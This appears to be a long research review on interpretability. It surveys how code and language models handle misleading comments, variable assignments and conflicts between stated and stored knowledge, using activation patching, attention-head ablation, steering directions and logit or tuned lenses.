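In the missing version, the comment and code agree again. A researcher could copy states from it into the version with altered code, which has the same code but the opposite comment. The comment would change from "even" to "odd" as before, but this would remove a conflict instead of creating one. If the same tokens acted as carriers, they would seem to transmit the comment's meaning whether it is true or false. Carriers that appeared only when the comment was false would be much better evidence that the model represents conflict.

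Alternatively, some patches may merely damage the model. Damage that eliminated the preference between the two answers would give an average score of 0.5 over the two patching directions, close to the carriers' median of 0.52. This explanation seems unlikely for such similar prompts, but only a control experiment can rule it out.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses a control of this kind in natural language. The prompts redefine a familiar word, for instance so that "small" means "big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". A neutral version replaces "small" in both places with a word that has weak associations. The word "big" stays the same, so its position is comparable to a carrier token's.

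Wang copied states from the neutral version of the prompt into the conflicting one. Patching the states at the two changed words recovered between 0.59 and 0.89 of the lost margin in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Also patching the state at the unchanged word "big" raised this to between 0.92 and 1.06. As a control, Wang kept the first two patches but replaced the state at "big" with the state at the corresponding word in a different prompt. Recovery fell in every case tested, so the state at "big" contributed something specific to its own prompt.

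The separate logits explain part of that result. The mismatched states also lowered the logit of the familiar but wrong answer, but they lowered the right answer's logit much more, so the margin got worse. For code, an equivalent control would take the state at `0` from an unrelated pair of functions and report the logits for `True` and `False` separately. Wang's experiment is a limited guide to the results of such a control because it covers only words redefined as their opposites, with 32 prompts for four of the models and 14 for the fifth. Wang cites the study by Abdelsalam and colleagues, but nobody appears to have repeated their patching experiment on code yet.

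Misleading names and misleading comments may affect the model differently. The published results do not show whether they do, because they pool both kinds of cue from the 45 triplets and compare only altered cues with altered code. Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) found in *Inside Out* that code models represent comments as a distinct concept in their hidden states, and even distinguish inline comments, multiline comments and Javadoc, the standard documentation format for Java. A variable name has no such separate status, since it is part of the code that the model has to follow. It also usually occurs several times, so a single misleading name could influence the answer from several positions, while a misleading comment typically starts from one.

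The published results also pool models that gave the wrong answer with models that answered correctly despite the cue. All 720 runs count towards the number of carriers, including those where the edit shifted the logits without changing the answer. The researchers argue that two fixed candidate answers give a valid contrast whatever the model wrote. That is reasonable for tracing influence, but explaining the errors would call for comparing the two groups directly. If carriers were just as strong in models that answered correctly, something else would have to account for the difference between right and wrong answers, such as the strength of the evidence from the code.

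### Which attention heads move the information?

Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that these patches can't identify which component brought information about "odd" to `0`. They present their map as a way to narrow the search, and suggest path patching and removing individual components as next steps.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies that kind of analysis to a related conflict in natural language. It studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and then chooses between several options. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. The researchers moved every name onto a different option's description, much as a programmer might give one function another function's name. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the state at that token.

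On a sample of 320 altered questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, the rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect. The team had chosen these layers using two types of question, and on two other types the rate also fell, from 75.0% to 19.4%.

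Patching gave a consistent result. Copying the marker states from the original question into the altered one restored the preference for the right description from layer 16 onwards. Blocking attention identifies when the model reads the name, while patching identifies when the result is present at the marker. Their agreement makes the location much more convincing than either result alone.

No single attention head was responsible. The most influential one changed the rate by 8.8 points, and the top ten accounted for 29% of the summed effect of all heads. If the effect is spread as widely in code models, a search for a single head responsible for following misleading comments would fail. The average attention weight on the names predicted which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not which heads mattered (correlation 0.01).

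Khan and colleagues also examined two versions of the model trained with shuffled and random names. On the altered questions, these versions followed the name only 11% and 16% of the time. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, the figure rose to between 56% and 58%. The training had given the descriptions more weight without removing the influence of names. Similarly, a code model that answers correctly despite a false comment could still carry the comment's meaning to the last token, where stronger evidence from the code outweighs it.

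Differences between the models limit the comparison. Laya is an encoder, so every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the left-to-right argument about `odd` and `0` doesn't apply to it. Its layer numbers shouldn't be carried over to code models. Before the experiment, the researchers wrongly predicted that Laya would read the names in the first third of the network. Nine of the twelve predictions they could score failed.

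The method carries over to the Qwen example, where a researcher could block attention to `odd` from `0`, from the last token, or from both, instead of using path patching. If blocking either connection alone had little effect but blocking both had a large effect, each route could replace the other.

Research on attention in code models has so far not tried to locate where a misleading comment or name acts. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) directed models' attention towards a program's backward slice, the statements that can affect its output. This recovered much of the accuracy that models had lost on obfuscated Java programs, so attention to the relevant statements evidently matters in output prediction. But obfuscation mostly removes helpful names and adds clutter, without supplying a false description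 that competes with the code, and the experiment wasn't designed to find the attention heads that would attend to one.

### Longer programs and subtler conflicts

The 45 triplets contain clear contradictions in short functions, but Abdelsalam and colleagues accept that real conflicts are often less obvious. A comment may be outdated only for an unusual input, a name may describe only part of what a function does, or a description may leave out a side effect. Most inputs then give the same result under both interpretations, and researchers often can't remove the conflict by changing a single word.

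Distance may also matter. In a short function, the edited word and the code that contradicts it are only a few dozen tokens apart, and a handful of tokens between them can serve as carriers. If a comment and the relevant code are in different functions, the information has to cross far more text, and it could travel directly or through many more intermediate tokens. We can't tell which would happen from the median of one carrier per run.

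The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. The researchers chose four with 7 to 8 billion parameters because patching requires access to the internal states and a separate run for every location. They caution that larger models, closed models and models that use tools may behave differently. Patching is also harder in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning might restate the comment or work through the code, and the experiment would then have to trace the conflict through hundreds of tokens that differ between the two runs.

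Patching can't yet handle some conflicts that coding agents face when they edit whole projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) introduces 40 small Python projects in which an instruction file asks for one coding convention and the existing code consistently uses another. Each project has three to eight working modules, and adding the requested feature requires choosing between the two conventions four or five times. The code's convention is spread across several files, so changing one token would not switch the code to the other convention. Rewriting the modules would usually change the number of tokens, so the original and rewritten prompts would no longer line up for patching.

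## How does the model carry competing values and choose between them?

Abdelsalam and colleagues traced information from a misleading comment to the model's answer, but their patches can't explain how the model chooses when the prompt supports two answers. That choice is simpler to study in variable assignments, because a program can contain many candidate values and the rules of the language determine which one is right.

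### Following a chain of assignments

The small model that Wu and colleagues trained has 37.8 million parameters, with eight attention heads in each of its 12 layers. The last line of each program asks for the value of one variable, as in this shortened example:

```
b = 8
d = 2
q = b
e = d
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, three steps back from `z`. The lines about `d` and `e` form a distractor chain that leads to a different value. In early trials with simpler programs, models could do well without tracking variables, for instance by answering with the value from the longest chain. The final dataset therefore has several long chains in each program.

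Training went through three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the number on the first line or, if there was one, the number on the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. After a long plateau, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

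To find out how the finished model gets from `z` to 8, the researchers changed the 8 to another digit and patched states from the changed program into the original one. Patching worked at the `8` itself, then in later layers at the `b` in `q = b` and at the `q` in `z = q`, and finally at the `z` and the colon of the last line. The value therefore moves down the chain from one right-hand side to the next, and the unchanged `b` and `q` act as carrier tokens. Writing 6.5 for head 5 in layer 6, these heads do most of the work:

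| Stage | Attention heads |
|---|---|
| First step of the chain | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| Second and third steps | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Transfer to the final colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Because 8.3 contributes to more than one step, the model seems to reuse an operation instead of learning a new one for each step.

A head also has to find the right line to copy from. The state at each right-hand side holds both the number and the name of the variable on the left, along different directions. When the researchers swapped only the 10 directions that carry the number, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time. Swapping only the 26 directions that carry the name changed the answer as predicted 87% of the time. A head at the `b` in `q = b` can therefore find an earlier line labelled `b` and copy its number.

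The model seems to track little beyond what it needs for the answer, rather than keeping a full table of variables. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the values of assigned variables at most 31% of the time, and the complete program state 9% of the time.

Some of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. In four-step programs, the patching signal disappears after the second right-hand side, but the model still answers correctly. The model also stays accurate on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer isn't near the top, although a mechanism that moves the value one step per layer would run out of layers before reaching 13 steps. However, a 13-step chain in a program of 16 assignments leaves room for only three other lines, so an easier strategy may work there.

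The first-line shortcut also persisted through training. When a chain has several steps and its number is on line 1, the model copies that number directly to the final colon in layer 1. At the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of the programs with the answer on line 1.

Keeping the shortcut makes the model less accurate on some programs. When the researchers varied program length, accuracy stayed high for answers on line 2 or later, but for answers on line 1 it fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The general method should have handled those programs too. A model can evidently learn a reliable method and still give wrong answers when it uses a shortcut instead. This is one way a code model might follow a comment despite being able to work through the code.

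It is less clear whether the shortcut and the general method compete within a single prompt. Wu and colleagues changed only the number that determines the correct answer. When that number is further down the program, the model might still carry the number on line 1 to the colon but choose the correct one, or it might never carry the line-1 number there. Changing the line-1 number in those programs would show which happens.

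### Variable binding in larger models

A small model trained on one task can show that transformers are able to learn variable tracking, and it is simple enough for researchers to trace most of its steps. A large code model may still use different heads, or even a different method. The small model was trained without English text, so it hasn't learned to follow comments or to form expectations from variable names. The published examples also assign each variable only once, so they don't test whether a later assignment replaces an earlier one, as when `x = 7` follows `x = 3`.

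Wu and colleagues review some evidence from pretrained models. Davies and colleagues (2023) narrowed the retrieval of variable values in arithmetic problems in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one feed-forward block, all acting at the last token. Feng and Steinhardt found that large enough Pythia and LLaMA models mark an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, which they call binding IDs. These vectors still worked when the researchers transplanted them from one task to another. In later work, Feng and colleagues could often read the correct pairing, such as a person and their occupation, from the hidden states even when bias or an adversarial prompt had made the model's answer wrong.

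*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) probes five pretrained models on real code to identify a variable's role, such as whether it holds the most recent value in a loop. The main test compares pairs of programs in which an edit changes that role. At the variable's name in the assignment, the probes were right in only 50–59% of pairs (chance is 50%). They were right in 79–92% at the end of the statement and in 86–92% at an extra mention of the variable that the researchers added. The name often comes before the expression that determines the role, and in those cases the model's state at the name can't reflect the edit. For the same reason, a search for the two values in `x = 3` and `x = 7` should start at the numbers and the tokens after them, not at `x`.

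### Separating the request from the answer

A question about a variable has two ingredients, the request (which variable?) and the context (the assignments). Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether a model handles them in different layers. They copied the state at the last token from one prompt into another prompt with a different context and a different request. An invented pair of programs shows the logic:

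| Run | Assignments | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `x = 3`, `y = 7` | `x` | 3 |
| Destination | `x = 5`, `y = 9` | `y` | 9 |

If the copied state already contains the answer to the source prompt, the patched model should answer 3. If it contains only the request for `x`, later layers will look up `x` in the destination prompt's assignments and the model should answer 5, which is wrong for both original prompts.

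In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, answered questions about short stories while its activations at the last position were replaced with those from a source prompt, which had a different story and question. Patching before layer 13 had no effect, and patching after layer 27 mostly produced the source prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the patched model answered the source question from the target story as reliably as it answers ordinary questions. The middle layers at the last position therefore hold the request, and later layers retrieve the answer from the context.

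Variengien and Winsor repeated this with 18 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks from six domains. The domains include code (tasks about Python type hints), translation, factual recall and variable binding in word problems. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was at least 70% accurate to begin with. In 98 of these, the mixed answer got at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The method also worked when one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after, so the copied state reflects the question's meaning and not just its wording or position.

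The division between the two steps largely fails in big models when the task is only to repeat a pattern, such as completing a name that appeared earlier. Variengien and Winsor suggest that both steps are so simple in these tasks that they happen in the same layers.

The division also doesn't hold for individual components. Of the heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most to the answer in Pythia-2.8B, only 18% were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same prompt. Some heads helped only when the answer was one particular city, such as Cusco. Attention is only part of the mechanism. Making every head attend as it would for a new question raised the new answer's probability to only 14%, while patching the request raised it to 69%. The researchers think late feed-forward blocks account for the difference.

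Their dataset also excludes conflicts, because every request has exactly one correct answer in the context. The results show how a model selects the right item when asked for it, but not how it chooses between competing values.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to a conflict, the researchers inserted a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that placed the story in a different city. Pythia-12B then named the correct city only 15.5% of the time. This rose to 97.5% when they copied in the middle-layer state from a single clean prompt, whose answer was never a possible answer in the test prompts. The inserted text had apparently changed what the model was retrieving, while the story's city remained available to later layers. A misleading comment might work differently, because it can change how the model represents the function itself.

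### Memory heads and context heads

If late layers retrieve the answer, particular attention heads might specialise in one source. The experiments on this use natural-language facts rather than code, and most test conflicts between a statement in the prompt and knowledge stored in the model's weights.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital of France. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt, over a window of about nine layers at a time. The prediction depended first on attention to the question's relation ("capital of") and then on attention to its subject. In later layers, when the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, and blocking attention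 to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. Attention to the subject seems to help the model recall the stored fact, while attention to the stated capital copies the false one.

Jin and colleagues then scored all 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL. Some heads in the middle and late layers mainly supported the stored answer, and others mainly supported the answer stated in the prompt. They called these memory heads and context heads, and proposed that the two groups have mutually exclusive roles. On questions about capitals, averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the same heads also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, though often less strongly.

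One experiment included both a statement giving the true capital and one giving a false capital in the prompt. This is closer to a conflict between two pieces of information in code. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, and it now mostly copied that answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. A small change to the prompt can therefore shift the model from recall to copying. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the attention heads they identified may have other functions, and that they hadn't tested how removing these heads affects a model's other abilities.

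### Heads that switch sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenged the idea of fixed roles by changing how the prompt presents the false answer. One version uses a single false sentence, as Jin and colleagues did, and the other a coherent paragraph that supports the same false claim. They removed one head at a time from the small model Gemma 2B on questions about capitals. For the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence version, the probability of the answer in the prompt changed as follows:

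| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Li and colleagues call all four context heads, although a head whose removal makes the context answer more likely would normally count as a memory head. Whichever label is used, the reversal disproves the claim that influential heads always keep their roles. But with only four heads, one model and one kind of fact, the result doesn't show how often heads switch.

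Whole attention blocks also had inconsistent effects. Li and colleagues removed each layer's attention block and checked whether the probability of the memory answer consistently rose across prompts with no conflict, prompts with a false sentence and prompts with a false paragraph. Removing the block had this effect for only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and one feed-forward block.

Combining useful head removals didn't reliably help. With a supporting paragraph, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a head that lowered the memory answer's probability in the original run may raise it after the change.

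Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JUICE ("Just Run Twice") around this problem. They first use four examples to find heads that push towards the desired source in every type of prompt. The model then runs once without changes while the method records those heads' outputs. In a second run, the method adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs, with a positive or negative sign depending on the head. The size and direction of each correction therefore come from the original run, not from one that earlier corrections have already altered. The table gives Gemma's accuracy in recalling the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact:

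| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Removing heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Scaling heads in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JUICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The gain from running the model twice supports the explanation that interventions interfere with each other. It also means that some heads have consistent effects, because JUICE selects heads for consistency and transfers from questions about capitals to the other facts. Role reversal shows that not every influential head can be treated as a specialist, but a smaller group could still have stable effects.

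A simplified model explains how one head can serve both sources. Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer that has to recall facts and copy repeated patterns, and showed that a single head in its second layer can do both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the context answer wins if

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the context answer and to the subject of the stored fact. C₃ and C₄ set how much each contributes to the logits once the head attends to it. If C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the context side is 7.4 and the memory side is 5.4, so the model gives the context answer. Raising C₄ to 3 brings the memory side to 8.2, so the model gives the memory answer instead. The larger product determines the answer in this model, with no separate step for weighing the sources, so the answer can change even when the head stays the same.

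### A direction for choosing the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that chooses between sources instead of the attention heads that retrieve each answer. Their prompts contain a false statement, a question and an instruction to either follow or ignore the context. Two prompts that differ only in the instruction have the same candidate answers, so patching activations between them locates the mechanism that makes the choice.

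The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task and patched the outputs of attention blocks at the last token. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they switched the model to the context answer, that answer remained improbable in the intermediate states until after layer 24. The middle layers seem to determine which source to use, and later layers then load the answer. This resembles the division that Variengien and Winsor found, if the choice of source is treated as part of the request.

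Minder and colleagues then searched the state after layer 16 for a single direction that controls the choice. If u is a direction of length 1 and h is the hidden state, the intervention is

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The first two terms remove whatever the state already contains along u, and the last adds a fixed amount. The experiment used c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for prior knowledge, and left the instruction out of the prompt. A question counted as correct only if the model answered correctly with both settings. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions and no intervention.

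The same direction worked in the version of the model without this fine-tuning, so it isn't purely a product of the fine-tuning. That version succeeded on 73% of questions using the direction, compared with 45% when it had only written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across 12 combinations of Llama model, training and prompt format, the model was more accurate when the two instructions separated the states more clearly along u (correlation 0.91).

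Their arithmetic test is the closest to code. The context reassigns a number, as in `5 = 9`, and the question is `(5 + 1) / 2`. The answer is 3 using prior knowledge and 5 using the context. Steering the model without fine-tuning gave both answers correctly in only 41% of cases. Minder and colleagues note that the models do better when they can copy the answer from the context, but here they have to calculate with the new value. A misleading comment on `compute` creates the same difficulty, because the model has to apply the rule described in the comment to 4.

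When researchers train a direction to flip a model's answers, the flips show that the model's later layers respond to that direction. They are weaker evidence that the model sets the direction itself when a prompt contains a conflict but no instruction about which source to prefer, as is normal when a comment contradicts its code.

### Wording, framing and conflicts in memory

Later experiments suggest that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memory answers by 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it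 by up to 38.8 points in some Ministral 3 models. A ranking of heads based on one template may therefore depend more on that template than on the model.

Large models are also sensitive to framing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only a question and a statement contradicting its own knowledge, it followed the statement 99.1% of the time. The rate was 85.1% when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Instructing five models to use their own knowledge lowered their rates to between 6% and 71%. These behavioural results can't identify the components responsible, but they show that a useful account of how models choose between the prompt and their own knowledge has to include the task.

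Both competing values can also be in the model's weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. They compared each model with a version trained without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions became steadily more certain of an answer until layer 40. After that, the version trained on contradictions became less certain, while the other continued to become more certain. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

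Patching individual heads changed the answers more reliably than patching whole attention layers. A test for a shared mechanism used the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. In Qwen3-4B, patching these 24 shared heads flipped 51.5% of the answers, while patching 30 heads chosen separately for each conflict flipped 92.1%. On real-world facts that have changed or are in dispute, the shared heads flipped 14.2% and the separately chosen heads flipped 35.4%.

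Pham and colleagues conclude that different circuits probably retrieve the competing facts and the strongest signal determines the output. They don't claim to have ruled out a universal conflict circuit, since their search was coarse and covered only attention heads. Their results fit the simplified model of Li and colleagues, in which the choice results from competing contributions and no separate component makes it.

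### Testing for fixed heads in code models

None of this shows how a code model chooses between a comment and the code beneath it. In the factual experiments, the model can copy or recall an answer, such as "Rome" or "Paris". For `compute(4)`, the cue-consistent answer `False` doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model must evaluate an expression to get the execution-consistent answer. A head could carry the comment's meaning to the last token without directly promoting `False`, and there may be no equivalent of a memory head that retrieves the result of running the code.

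A test for fixed heads would first measure how removing each head changes the margin between the two answers. As with probes, the prompts need all four combinations of comment and code. Otherwise, a head that simply favours `False` could appear to follow comments.

The researchers would then keep the selected heads fixed and test them on new material, including reworded or longer comments, misleading names and different operations. A head that reliably favours the cue should have an effect in the same direction across these tests. Removing the head on prompts without comments would show whether the removal just damages the model, and removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers would provide a baseline. Because removing one head can change the effect of removing another, the researchers would also need to test the heads together, both by removing them and by adding back outputs recorded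 in an unmodified run, as JUICE does.

Even a head that passed all these tests might only carry the cue. To show that a component chooses between the comment and the code, researchers would have to transfer the choice without the answer. They could take a state from a `compute` prompt in which the model followed the comment and copy it into a prompt about `pick(3, 8)`, where the comment suggests 8 and the code returns 3. The answer should move towards 8 if the state contains a general preference for comments, but not if it contains only the answer `False` or the idea of oddness.

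Copying the state would also copy information about which function to evaluate, so it would be better to swap only the part that represents the preference. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies a suitable method, distributed alignment search, to a different judgement, whether a program is correct. The method learns which part of the last token's state controls the model's yes-or-no verdict, swaps only that part between prompts, and measures how often the verdict changes as intended on prompts not used for the search.

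If the same heads passed these tests across wordings, kinds of cue and programs, that would be good evidence that a fixed set of heads arbitrates between the values. Given the natural-language results, it is more likely that a direction in the middle layers transfers between programs, while the heads that write to it and read from it change with the prompt. If neither the heads nor the direction transferred, the choice would probably be a sum of contributions specific to each prompt, and the model would have no general preference for the cue or the implementation.

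## When does information inside the model become the predicted token?

Attention can carry competing values to the end of the prompt, but the predicted token depends on the logits, which the model normally computes only after its last layer. Researchers can also compute logits from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, to see which tokens score highest at each layer.

The standard tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a hidden state from any layer and applies the two steps that normally follow the last one:

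lens logits = W · norm(h(l))

Here h(l) is the state after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the output matrix, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, the lens repeats the model's own computation, so it must reproduce the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) verifies this for every prompt.

For `compute(4)`, two rows of W matter:

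lens margin = (w_True − w_False) · norm(h(l))

A positive margin means that the state favours `True`. Apart from the normalisation, the lens margin is a linear probe whose weights come from the output matrix instead of a training set. It can't pick up accidental patterns in training examples, but it responds to only one direction. Suppose the state at layer 12 records that the function tests for evenness, in a direction at right angles to w_True − w_False. The lens margin is then 0, even if later layers use this information to produce `True`. Lincroft and colleagues warn that the lens can miss information in this way, and that it can also mislead in the opposite way, because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first later.

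### Why early layers are hard to read

Barez and colleagues point out that the logit lens assumes a state is already in the format the output matrix needs. Training imposes that format only on the last layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses the lens only on the last ten layers. It treats even those readings as a sign of what is decodable, not as causal evidence.

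The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned-lens logits = W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The matrix A(l) and vector b(l) translate a middle-layer state into the final format. As *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes, researchers fit them on general text so that the lens's probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. The model itself doesn't change. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first:

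| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 (last) | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The logit lens underestimates the early layers, but most of the improvement comes late under either lens.

The tuned lens can also mislead. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it may show what later layers usually do with a state rather than what the state already favours. If a state contains little information about the next token, the lens's best prediction is a common token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that in the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early choices had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret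 the early choices as statistical guesses by the model. The lens might produce the same guesses from uninformative states, though the researchers ran further tests of the lens to address this.

Their results for questions with fixed options are more relevant to a choice between `True` and `False`. The valid options reached the top ranks by about the middle of the network, but their order settled later. On a sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, whatever the final answer. A patching experiment supported this timing: the model still answered A, B, C or D when a state from a sentiment question was copied into a multiple-choice question at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when the state was copied at a later layer. In a code prompt, a lead for `True` halfway through the network may likewise be a default unrelated to the function.

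### When code tokens appear

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, used the logit lens on CodeLlama 7B, which has 32 layers. The model had to complete lines such as `print(str(1` with the right number of closing parentheses, which it produces as a single token. When the line needed two, the correct token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 and first ranked highest at layer 25. When the line needed three or four, the correct token ranked highest only in the final layers.

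Attention head 24 in layer 27 attends to the innermost unclosed call, which is useful for counting, but it always promotes the token with exactly two parentheses, so it helps in some cases and does harm in others. A head in layer 30 attends to the same place and promotes the token with the correct number. A late component can therefore turn relevant information the model holds about the code into the wrong token.

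A model may also assign high probability to related words before it settles on the expected token. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025), CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translated snippets between seven programming languages. The expected tokens had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, English words and keywords from various programming languages rose in probability faster than the expected token, then declined as it took over. In one translation from Java to Rust, which writes a range as `..`, the logit lens showed words such as `until` and `through` at that position. The study used the logit lens because a tuned lens, which is fitted to the final prediction, might have hidden these intermediate words. When a prompt contains conflicting information, a researcher who tracks only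 `True` and `False` could therefore miss an earlier stage at which "even" or "odd" is more probable.

In older code models, too, intermediate predictions matched the final output mostly in late layers. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, each with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In CodeGen-Mono, the top token at each layer almost never matched the final prediction before layer 20, and agreement rose steeply only from layer 28 or 29. PolyCoder had some agreement in the first few layers, then less, then a similar rise. Agreement came later when there was more preceding text. However, the study decoded the output of each feed-forward block, not the residual stream. A block that adds nothing to an answer already in the stream would count as disagreeing, so these figures don't show at which layer the answer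 first appears.

### Readable before it is usable

A lens and a probe both replace the model's remaining layers with a separate calculation. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a test that keeps those layers. They generated 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers and ran them through 16 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The programs fall into six families: passing a value along, arithmetic, conditionals, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Every prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the next token is the answer.

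The probe takes the state at the last token and classifies it as one of the ten digits or as an eleventh class, "no single digit". Chen and colleagues trained the eleventh class on similar programs with longer answers, so that the probe didn't have to output a digit when the state contained no clear answer.

The other test, context-stripped decoding, uses activation patching:

1. Run the full prompt and save the state at the last token after layer l.
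2. Start a second run that contains only the closing comment, without the program.
3. Replace the state at its last token after layer l with the saved one.
4. Let the model's own remaining layers compute the logits.
5. Subtract the logits that the short prompt gives without any replacement.

Step 5 is necessary because the short prompt by itself makes the model favour some digits, particularly 1. If the result still favours the correct digit, the later layers can decode the answer from the state without further access to the code.

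For each program, Chen and colleagues call the answer "available" at the first layer where the probe is correct, and "ready" at the first layer where the probe and context-stripped decoding are both correct. They call the interval between these layers "brewing". In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, or about 38% of the network's depth. Across the 16 models, the average ranged from 24% to 42% of network depth.

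Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Readiness requires a correct probe, so it can never come before availability. The probe was correct no later than context-stripped decoding in 74.2% of cases, which is fairer evidence. Taking the first correct layer can also count lucky guesses, but the average gap stayed at around ten layers when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row. They also kept the original prompt and blocked attention from the question to the code. The resulting accuracy curves closely matched those from context-stripped decoding (correlation 0.978), so the unusual short prompt probably doesn't explain the result.

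### Losing an answer that was ready

Each program whose answer becomes available has one of four outcomes:

- **Resolved:** the answer becomes ready, and the final output is correct.
- **Overprocessed:** the answer becomes ready, but the final output is wrong.
- **Misresolved:** the answer never becomes ready, and context-stripped decoding settles on one wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers, with an average probability of at least 0.5.
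- **Unresolved:** the answer never becomes ready, and no digit reaches that level.

These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the 0.1–5.9% of programs for which the probe was never correct:

| Program family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditionals | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
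| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
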